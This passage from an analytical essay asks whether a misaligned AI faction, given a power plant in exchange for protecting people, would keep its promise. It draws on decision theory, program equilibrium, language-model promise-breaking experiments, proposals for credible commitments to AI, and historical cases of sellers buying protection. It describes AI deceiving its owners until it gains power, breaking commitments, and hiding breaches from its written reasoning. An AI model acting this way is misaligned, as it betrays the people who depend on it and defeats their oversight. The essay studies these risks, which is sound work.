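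The faction might offer the owners tools for inspecting its mind, but the owners couldn't tell whether the tools worked. The institute warns that an AI able to design strong safeguards could also make them easy to get around.

### Promises made by a weaker AI

A promise might also fail because the AI that made it is no longer in charge. The institute argues that a weaker AI may sincerely want to commit itself but be unable to bind the more capable system it becomes. Its researchers cautiously compare this to the way most adults feel no duty to keep promises they made at age four.

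The sale could speed up this change, since the faction might use the plant's electricity to train its next version. If each new version had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the old promise, the chance that ten in a row would keep it would be only about 35 per cent.

A faction that knew how to pass its goals on to a successor could presumably pass on its promises too, and it would have a motive to if it cared about keeping its word. But the owners would then have to judge both its honesty and its skill at shaping a more capable mind, a skill people have not yet mastered.

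### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and he offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home. He can't pay until they arrive. He never does anything that is worse for himself, so he knows that he won't pay once he is home. Because he can't lie convincingly, the driver can see this and leaves him in the desert. In the sale of the plant, the owners are in the driver's position and the faction is in the stranded man's.

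Decision theorists disagree about what a rational hitchhiker should do if he gets home. Under causal decision theory, he should choose the act with the best effects. Paying can't bring about a rescue that has already happened, so he should keep the money. Under functional decision theory, which researchers at the institute developed, he should consider what follows from his whole way of deciding, including its effect on a driver who predicts it. The driver rescues him only if his reasoning would lead him to pay, so he should pay even after he is safe.

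A selfish faction could come out ahead by being the kind that pays, if the owners were good enough at reading it. The plant is worth 100 to the faction and protection costs it 40. Suppose the owners judge correctly with probability p, whichever kind of faction they face, and sell only if they judge that it will pay. A faction that would pay can expect 60p, and one that wouldn't can expect 100(1 − p). Paying is the better policy if

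60p > 100(1 − p)

which holds when p is above 62.5 per cent. At 90 per cent, a faction that would pay expects 54 and one that wouldn't expects only 10. If the owners are merely guessing, the figures are 30 and 50, so it is better to be a cheat.

This reasoning works only if the owners' decision depends on what the faction would really do later. The institute points out that a superintelligence might conclude after its release that people were desperate enough to release any AI, whether or not it meant to help them. It would then have no reason to reward them. Similarly, owners who badly needed protection might sell to a faction they distrusted, and a faction that knew this would gain nothing from being trustworthy.

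The institute also suggests that most AIs would be neither reliably honest nor reliably dishonest. They might keep promises only to those who could predict whether they would keep them, just as a car dealer might be honest only with mechanics. On this view, the owners could infer little about how an AI would treat them from its good record with other AIs.

### Programs that read each other's code

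Computer programs can sometimes read one another well enough to solve the hitchhiker's problem. Two selfish players who meet once in a prisoner's dilemma would normally both defect. But each player could instead send a program that can read the other's code before acting. A pair of programs is in "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by sending a different one.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate even if they meet only once. But they stop cooperating if one copy's code is changed at all, even by adding a comment that doesn't affect how the program runs.

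The institute's researchers found a sturdier solution, which they called FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the difficulty. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument roughly as follows:

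1. If a proof of P existed, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
2. The formal system in which FairBot searches can itself prove step 1, because the step follows from FairBot's code.
3. Löb's theorem holds that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
4. The system therefore proves P, and each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

If the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it. Two FairBots cooperate even when written in different programming languages.

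Rival factions might use something like this to make promises to each other, such as not to bid against each other for the owners' plants. People couldn't join in, because a modern AI is a vast collection of numbers from which nobody can deduce what it would do after years of growth. The institute uses proof only as a stand-in for good reasoning about another mind, but it thinks people can't yet reason about AIs well enough either.

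A related program, PrudentBot, cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. Owners should avoid being willing to sell to any faction that asks, because that would put them in the same position as the program that cooperates with everyone.

The owners could ask another AI to assess the faction's honesty. That would help if they already had a capable AI they trusted. Otherwise, they would first have to judge that AI's honesty.

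### Could training make a faction honest?

Developers may be able to train AI systems to keep their promises. The institute accepts that weaker AIs may do so, especially if they were trained to talk like honourable people and that manner still governs most of their behaviour. But it expects this training to fail in a superintelligence. Evolution gave people appetites for food that helped their ancestors reproduce, and those appetites later led people to invent ice cream. An AI trained to keep deals might similarly end up wanting something that only resembles keeping them. For example, a faction might lock the townspeople in a shelter and consider its promise of protection kept.

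Nobody can test this prediction on a superintelligence yet, and the institute's account of human honour gives some reason to doubt it. Even if natural selection rewarded only a good reputation, it produced people who keep promises that nobody will ever check. A crude process can therefore instil more honesty than self-interest requires. Developers can also reward honesty directly, by choosing examples in which an AI keeps a promise against its own interests, and the AI learns from text by people who admire such behaviour. The claim that training could not work therefore seems too strong, though the owners would still need to know that it had worked.

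The faction already pursues its own goals outside human control, which its developers presumably tried to prevent, so its history is not encouraging. Its training might still have made it honest, but the owners couldn't assume so. That honesty might also be most reliable while the faction was fairly weak and needed the owners anyway, and fail once it was strong enough to do without them.

### How language models treat their promises

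Some recent experiments put current language models in games where they can break a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games, with groups of three to five players. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. Each game lasted one round, and the model faced no penalty for changing its mind.

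On average, the models broke their announced promise in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. They did so 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but only 38.4 per cent of the time when their gain would leave the group worse off. When they broke a promise, most models usually did not mention it in their written reasoning.

The researchers had assigned these promises, so the models were breaking commitments they had not chosen. A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let three models write their own announcements. Groups of five played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted.

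| Model | Game in which it broke fewest promises | Game in which it broke most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

None of the models was equally honest in every kind of dealing, so the owners could not use a model's honesty in one kind to predict its honesty in another. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90 per cent of the breaches matched what the model had written beforehand in its private plan. Shi and colleagues caution that such a plan may not show how the model reached its decision.

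Breaking a promise sometimes helped the other players. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. If all of them order a cheap meal, each gets a payoff of 3, and if all order an expensive one, each gets 2. But a single diner who orders the expensive meal gets 6.8, because the others pay most of the extra cost. The GPT models nearly always broke their promises and got 2 each. The Llama models broke theirs just as often, but by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, so each got 2.99.

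When the researchers mixed the models, one Llama among four GPT models earned 0.82 a round while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude models, it earned 0.02 while the others earned 2.62. It seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments, and it did even worse when it announced last, after receiving all of theirs. When Claude and GPT models played together, they soon stopped lying, but only because they began to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive meal. They came to trust one another's announcements more but earned no more than before.

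These results are very weak evidence of how a powerful faction would behave. The researchers told the models to maximize their own outcome, so a model that bluffed may have been following instructions. The players also acted simultaneously, whereas the faction would decide after receiving the plant. A closer test would give a model something valuable in return for a promise, remove every later reward or penalty, and check whether it kept the promise. Even that test would be limited, because the model would have no power to gain by breaking its promise. Shi and colleagues warn against using the follow-up's rates as estimates for AI systems in use.

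### When protection costs almost nothing

A faction that had won its contest might be so rich that protecting a few towns would hardly matter to it. For yearly deliveries, the faction keeps its promise if v − r ≥ c/δ, so a lower cost of protection, c, makes the promise easier to keep. With deliveries worth 10 a year and a discount factor of 0.9, the effect is large:

| Yearly cost of protection (c) | Dependence needed (c/δ) | Highest fallback at which the promise holds | Total saved by default after a complete sale |
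|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.44 | 5.56 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 9.56 | 4 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 9.96 | 0.4 |

If protection costs only 0.04 a year, the faction will keep its promise even if it could replace more than 99 per cent of what the owners supply. But after a complete sale its dependence on the owners is zero, which is below the threshold c/δ whenever protection costs anything. A lower cost reduces what a selfish faction gains by defaulting but gives it no reason to keep its promise. The institute likewise expects a superintelligence to refuse even a small sacrifice for an old promise.

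Low protection costs matter more if the faction cares a little about keeping its word. After a complete sale, it protects the owners as long as it values keeping its word at least as much as c, the yearly cost of protection. If protection costs 4 a year, the faction would have to care a lot about its word, but if it costs 0.04, caring slightly about its word or about people would be enough. However, the cost may rise. A faction that valued its word at 0.05 a year would let the towns fall in a year when defending them cost 1.

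Growing rich may not reduce what the faction gives up by protecting people, either, because they would still be using land and electricity that it could use itself. If it gives up 0.4 a year now by leaving those resources alone, and it learns to produce ten times as much from them, it will give up 4 a year.

Some AIs may want very little. An AI that cared only about receiving high scores from its training process might have no use for more resources once it was sure of getting those scores. Whatever it saved by defaulting would be worth nothing to it, so c would in effect be zero. After a complete sale, the condition would become 0 ≥ 0. The faction would neither gain nor lose by protecting the owners, so its choice could depend on some trivial convenience.

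Such an AI would be a much better partner if it could get its scores only from people, because it would still depend on them after it had the plant, at least until it found a way to produce the scores itself. But an AI that wants so little is less likely to be competing for power. And if a rival threatened its supply of scores, it would have a reason to withdraw as many guards as it could from the towns to protect that supply.

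### Deals in which people make the promise

In the reverse bargain, people might offer to pay a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of its makers) later if it reveals those goals now. The AI has good reason to doubt the offer, because researchers routinely test AI systems on invented scenarios.

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes three remedies. A company could refuse to deceive its AIs about deals, even in experiments. It could choose an "honesty string", a sequence of characters it would place only beside true statements. It could promise to compensate AIs that harmed their own interests by helping people, especially if someone had deceived those AIs.

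Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. The company would mark its most important statements with honesty tags and stop outsiders from using them. It would record every authorized use, publish a compliance report each quarter and protect employees who exposed violations. It would also save the settings of every model it had deployed so that it could compensate the models later.

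A faction could adopt the same rules to reassure the owners, but most of them would lose their force:

| Remedy | When a company makes the promise | When the faction makes the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Marked statements that are always true | The company can stop staff and users from misusing the mark | The faction controls both the mark and the statement |
| Records and public reports | An employee can expose a breach | The faction writes the records, and its members may all be copies of one model |
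| Compensation for harm | Later investigators can work out what the company owes | The owners must trust another promise from the same faction |
| Saved copies of old models | The model that helped can still receive its payment | The version that made the promise may survive without having any power |

Marked statements might still be useful before the sale. If the owners caught the faction lying in even one of them, they would know not to sell. But a faction that was planning to default would be careful to tell the truth until it had the plant.

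In the discussion of *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, a reader asked why an AI would keep a deal when it could gain far more by breaking it. Cleo Nardo, who wrote the proposal, replied that an AI's incentive to comply is the payoff it expects from its best way of complying minus the payoff it expects from its best way of not complying. A believable payment raises the expected payoff from complying. Nardo limited the idea to AIs that could not yet overpower people. After a complete sale, the owners have no further payment to offer, so the AI's incentive to comply is −40.

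Nardo had also come to think that a promise's credibility would come mostly from the known habits of particular people, and less from legal or cryptographic devices. An AI has read a great deal about how people behave, so it would have some basis for trusting their promises, but the owners would have no comparable record of how a new kind of mind behaves.

The taxonomy of barriers to trade with misaligned AIs suggests that a generous offer can partly make up for doubts about whether the other side will deliver. This could work when a company is rich enough to offer an AI more. It works badly for owners who sell assets for protection, because the more protection they ask for, the more the faction saves by defaulting.

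## How did earlier sellers of assets for protection fare?

People have been buying protection from stronger parties for centuries, and the owners can study those cases because no AI faction yet has a long record of kept and broken promises. Roman smallholders gave their land to powerful neighbours, Native American nations ceded territory, Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its soil, and rebels have handed in their weapons at the end of civil wars. These sellers wanted much the same thing as the owners of the power plant, so their cases are a closer match than those of foreign mining companies or medieval hostages.

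### Land for a patron's protection

In the 440s, the Roman government in Gaul still collected heavy taxes but no longer provided much security. *On the Government of God*, by the Marseille priest Salvian (translated by Eva Sanford, 1930), describes small farmers who couldn't pay these taxes and couldn't take their fields with them if they fled. They put themselves under the protection of a rich landowner, signing over most of their property before they received any help. A farmer who did this was safe for the time being, but his sons inherited nothing, and the tax collectors often pursued them for tax on the land they had lost. Salvian complained that in this new kind of sale, where the patron sold protection, "the seller gives nothing and receives everything".

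Other farmers abandoned their land and became *coloni*, tenants bound to a rich man's estate. According to Salvian, the landowners took them in as free outsiders and later began to treat them as slaves. The farmers had nowhere else to live, so they had no good way to resist the new terms. They could hardly take the landowners to court either, since the emperors regarded such patronage as tax avoidance. One law imposed heavy fines on it, and another, from 468, tried to invalidate wills that supported it.

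The patron probably provided some protection, because he still needed people to farm the land and a tenant ruined by tax collectors would pay no rent. His incentive was close to that of the AI in Thompson's account, which taxes people instead of taking everything. It protected the farmers' survival much better than their freedom.

Historians now read Salvian with caution. He wanted to explain why God was punishing the Romans, so he had a reason to make the rich look wicked. Many of the people he calls poor also owned land. Marie Roux, in a commentary on Salvian's book, adds that he seems to have counted his own family among the lesser nobles wronged by the tax system. But she finds that he used the correct terms for taxes and officials and clearly knew how the system worked. His account of how the bargain went wrong is therefore believable, though we can't tell from it how many patrons behaved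 this way.

Some later sellers got better terms. Frankish scribes kept model documents to copy when drawing up agreements. In one from the early seventh century, printed in the Ames Foundation's *Documents of Continental Feudalism*, a married couple give an estate to a church and receive it back to use for as long as either lives. They may not sell any of it or let it lose value. When both have died, the church takes possession without going to court or asking the heirs. In practice, churches often leased such land back to the donor's successors, according to *Types of charters 2* from The Making of Charlemagne's Europe.

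These donors gave up title to their land at the start but handed over the land itself only when they no longer personally needed protection. The owners of the power plant could likewise give the faction title now and possession in thirty years. If the plant is worth 10 a year and the faction's discount factor is 0.9, the plant would be worth only about 4 to the faction on the day of the agreement, while thirty years of protection at 4 a year would cost it about 38. The faction would gain from the deal only if its discount factor were above about 0.96. A faction at war probably couldn't wait that long, unlike a monastery that expected to last forever.

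People with no land had less to bargain with. In a model document of the eighth century, a man who can't feed or clothe himself places himself under a lord for life. The lord will supply food and clothing according to the man's service, and the man will do work fit for a free person but may never leave. If either side tries to break the agreement, he must pay a penalty and the agreement still stands. A royal order of 816 let a man leave his lord on five grounds, such as an attempt to enslave him or a failure to defend him when the lord could have done so. This was an improvement, but a man who had given his lord an estate might have to leave without it. Other royal orders from the early ninth century mention complaints that bishops, abbots and counts were taking poor men's property.

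Rio (2008), in *High and Low*, argues that historians have focused so much on oppression that they have neglected what the weaker side could negotiate. Her examples include Cozbert, who in 816 gave the monastery of St Gall a detailed list of what he expected it to provide each year, including shoes and clothing. Rio's later article, *Self-sale and voluntary entry into unfreedom, 300-1100* (2012), argues that legal and literary sources give a very misleading picture of people who sold themselves into servitude. Cozbert's list is a good model for owners selling assets to an AI faction, because he would have known within a year whether the monastery had provided the items on it.

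The churches had a stronger party above them too. In 743 the Frankish rulers took some church land to support their army. They promised the churches a rent of twelve pence a year from each estate and the return of the land when its holder died, unless "necessity" required the rulers to grant it out again. The rulers would decide what was necessary, just as the faction would decide what counted as an emergency.

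### The Black Hills

The Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868 ended a war in which the Lakota Sioux and their allies had made the American forts on the Bozeman Trail, a route to the Montana goldfields, very hard to hold. The United States agreed to abandon the forts. According to Ellis's *Treaty of Fort Laramie*, the treaty also set the boundaries of the Great Sioux Reservation and protected the Sioux hunting grounds and the sacred Black Hills from white settlers. In return, the Sioux gave up their claims to land outside the reservation, apart from some hunting rights, and agreed to stop opposing the railways. The government promised them clothing for thirty years and food for four. Any later agreement to give up reservation land would need the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men to be valid.

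The treaty left enforcement to the United States. Under the *Treaty with the Sioux*, an American agent took evidence about attacks on people or property and sent it to the Commissioner of Indian Affairs in Washington. The commissioner's decision bound both sides unless the Secretary of the Interior revised it. The text printed as *Treaty with the Sioux Indians* also made the annuities a kind of collateral. If a Sioux harmed someone and the tribe refused to hand him over, the government could compensate the victim out of the money it owed the tribe. The Sioux held no similar collateral, so their only security was their ability to fight again.

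In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills. The army at first tried to keep prospectors out, but in late 1875 President Grant decided to stop resisting them. War followed in 1876, and the Sioux and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn. Congress then refused to pay for any more food for the Sioux until they gave up the Black Hills. The Sioux depended on that food, since the buffalo were disappearing and the army was taking their horses and weapons. About a tenth of the adult men signed the new agreement, far short of the three-quarters that the 1868 treaty required, and Congress took the land anyway in 1877.

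The promise lasted nine years, during which gold made breaking it more profitable for the government and the Sioux became less able to retaliate because of hunger. The treaty's carefully drafted rule about signatures protected them only while they could punish the government for ignoring it.

The Sioux began a legal claim in the 1920s, after Congress passed a law allowing them to sue. They lost in 1942, tried again before a special commission, and won in the Supreme Court in 1980. The court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus interest that raised the total to more than $100 million. The tribes refused the money because they wanted the land, and the award has since grown to more than $1 billion. Even in a country with working courts, a seller had to wait more than a century for a remedy, and it did not return the land.

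The United States has kept another of its treaties somewhat better. In 1794 it feared that the Six Nations of the Iroquois might join a war against it in the Ohio country. In the Treaty of Canandaigua, it recognized their land, promised never to disturb them in its use, and agreed to provide goods worth $4,500 a year. It still sends them cloth every year under the treaty, at little expense. But it broke its promise about the land when keeping it would have meant giving up a reservoir. In the 1960s, after the courts had ruled that Congress could override the treaty, it completed the Kinzua Dam, which flooded about 10,000 acres of a Seneca reservation.

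The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on its If Anyone Builds It website, uses broken treaties as a warning about AI. It says Europeans and their descendants behaved as if they were in the last round of a game, because the nations they betrayed could no longer retaliate. The Europeans also had little reputation for honesty to lose. This account fits the Black Hills well, but it doesn't explain why the United States kept sending cloth to the Six Nations long after they had ceased to be a military threat. A government may keep an inexpensive promise out of habit, law or honour.

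### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the third-largest arsenal in the world. It agreed to send them to Russia, the state it had most reason to fear.

Ukraine and Russia made part of this exchange in stages, so each side could count what it received and stop delivering if the other stopped. In January 1994, the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a statement under which Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations as the warheads arrived. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and Russia would send fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States helped to pay for the fuel and for dismantling the missiles. The staged exchange worked, and the last warhead left Ukraine by June 1996.

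The security promises had no such schedule. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the United Nations Security Council if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against it, and to consult if questions arose about their commitments. American negotiators insisted on calling these "assurances" instead of "guarantees" because they did not want the United States to be obliged to fight. Russia could also veto action by the Security Council.

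For a little over nineteen years, Russia kept its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. In early 2014, after protests drove out Ukraine's president, Russian troops seized Crimea, and Russia then backed an armed uprising in the east. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, but Russia refused to take part. President Putin suggested that a revolution might have created a new state, with which Russia had signed no agreement. In February 2022, Russia launched a full invasion. The United States and Britain responded to these attacks with sanctions, and later with large supplies of weapons, but did not send troops to fight.

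One of Ukraine's later transfers strengthened the country that attacked it. In 1999 Ukraine agreed to give Russia eleven bombers and more than 500 cruise missiles to settle a gas debt. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2022 that Russia was firing missiles from this stock at Ukraine.

People still argue about whether Ukraine gave up a usable weapon. Its officers guarded the warheads, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine had skilled engineers and a factory that had built some of the missiles, so it might eventually have gained control or built replacements. But it would have had to do so while short of money and under pressure from Washington and Moscow, and Russia could have attacked before it finished. John Mearsheimer's *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) argued that Ukraine should keep the weapons because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Steven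 Miller replied in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* that a Ukrainian arsenal would be more likely to create danger than to prevent it.

The invasion makes Mearsheimer's warning look prescient, but it doesn't show that keeping the warheads would have protected Ukraine. Ukraine got a fair price in fuel, money and recognition if it could never have used the warheads, since they would then have had little military value to it. If it could have used them within a few years, it gave up its best protection for a promise that nobody was bound to enforce. The owners of a power plant would face less doubt about what they were selling, because their plant already works.

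### Rebels who disarm

A civil war usually ends with the two sides under one government, so the rebels have to give up their army. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Barbara Walter (1997) argues that this is why so few civil wars end by agreement. Even if the two sides settle every issue they fought over, the rebels know the government could attack them once they disarm.

Walter studied 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held formal negotiations in 17 of them but reached a successful settlement in only 8, or about 20 per cent of all the wars. Over the same period, 55 per cent of wars between states ended through negotiation. This difference supports her explanation, because states can usually keep their armies after a settlement. She also found that talks always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed when none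 did, regardless of the two sides' aims, ideology or ethnicity. She argues that a guarantee is believable only if the outside power has its own interest in upholding the agreement, is willing to use force, and can show that it is willing.

The finding rests on so few settlements that "always" may be too strong. Outside powers might also prefer to guarantee agreements that would have held anyway. Virginia Page Fortna tested this objection in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) and found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is hardest to keep. After allowing for this, she estimated that their presence reduces the risk of another war by more than half. That supports Walter's main claim but implies that guarantees can fail.

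In Rwanda, a guarantee of protection failed disastrously. The government and the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front signed a peace agreement in 1993, and the United Nations sent about 2,500 peacekeepers to help implement it. In April 1994 extremists began to massacre the Tutsi minority and killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. The Front still had its army, so it resumed the war and took the country by July, but the extremists killed hundreds of thousands of Tutsi civilians, who had no army to defend them.

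Rebels may also be safer if they get a share of power that the government can't easily take back. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They found that peace was more likely to last when an agreement shared more kinds of power, such as political offices, territory, control of the army and economic resources. Owners who keep part of the power plant would be in a similar position to rebels who keep some power after disarming.

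But a government may later decide that the share is worth taking back. In 1972 Sudan ended a long war by giving the south its own regional government and absorbing many of the rebels into the national army. Prospectors found oil in the south in the late 1970s, and President Nimeiri moved to weaken southern control. He abolished the regional government in 1983, and war broke out again that year. Besides wanting the oil, he was trying to win over Islamist allies in the north, but the oil affected the bargain much as gold did in the Black Hills.

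A protector can also default through neglect. The FARC, Colombia's largest rebel group, disarmed in 2017 under United Nations monitoring. Since then, unknown or rival gunmen have killed more than 400 of its former fighters. The government did not resume the war against them, but it failed to keep them safe, and the United Nations was better able to record the killings than to prevent them.

### What the sellers still had

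The four kinds of bargain differ most in what the stronger side still needed after the transfer, who could enforce its promise of protection, and what the weaker side had kept.

| Sellers | What the buyer still needed from them | Outside enforcement | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallholders under a patron | Labour and rent | Little; imperial law opposed the bargain, and later kings set some limits | Often nothing, though donors to a church might keep their land for life |
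| The Sioux | Peace, while war was costly | None until American courts awarded money a century later | Weapons and horses, until the army took them |
| Ukraine | Gas pipelines to Europe and a naval base in Crimea | No duty to fight; sanctions and arms after the breach | An army |
| Disarming rebels | Usually little beyond continued peace | Peacekeepers in some cases | Offices or army posts in some cases |

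Some of these buyers held back because they still needed something from the seller, but only from actions that would have deprived them of it. A patron who depended on his tenants' work could still take away their freedom. Russia leased its naval base in Crimea from Ukraine, then took the whole peninsula in 2014.

Outside enforcement seems to have helped most when the enforcer was already present. A peacekeeping force can respond to the first violation, whereas Russia had already taken Crimea by the time Ukraine's partners had to decide what to do. The delay matters because a buyer that defaults may gain something it can then defend.

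What the sellers kept often affected how much they lost more than it affected whether the buyer broke its word. Ukraine's army was in poor condition in 2014, and Russia took Crimea almost without a fight. By 2022 the army was much stronger, and although it didn't deter the invasion, it stopped Russia from capturing Kyiv. The Rwandan Patriotic Front's army didn't save the peace agreement either, but it kept the Front from being destroyed.

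### Why the record may mislead

These cases are famous largely because of how they ended. Salvian would have had no reason to complain about a patron who quietly protected the same family for three generations. The surviving documents are selective too. Most of the Frankish agreements involve churches, and historians disagree about whether churches used these arrangements more than other landowners or just kept better records. The institute's examples are mixed. In eighteenth-century Bengal, the East India Company helped the commander Mir Jafar become ruler and soon held the real power, but the institute accepts that many rulers generously rewarded even their foreign supporters. Nobody can work out from such a collection how often buyers default. Of the four bodies of evidence, only Walter's study started from a list of all the cases and could count the failures.

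People who make promises to one another also tend to share some norms. The Sioux eventually won their case because American judges applied American law against their own government. Colombia's former rebels could appeal to voters, churches and foreign governments that thought promises of safety should be kept. Even Salvian expected his rich readers to feel ashamed. An AI faction might not care about law, public opinion or shame, in which case the human record overstates the owners' prospects.

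The need for labour has the same effect. Fifth-century landowners needed people to farm their estates, and governments need taxpayers. In these cases, the stronger side tended to treat people worst when it did not need them as workers. American settlers wanted the Black Hills but had little need for Sioux labour, and a faction that could run the power plant with its own machines would have similarly little need for human workers.

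The comparison with the Sioux may be too pessimistic in one respect. The American government broke its promise to them partly because it could not, or would not, control its own prospectors. The army that Grant sent to the Black Hills had trouble keeping miners out. New presidents also inherited promises they had not made. An AI faction might have no unruly settlers and no elections, and if it wanted to keep its word, it could probably make all of its parts comply.
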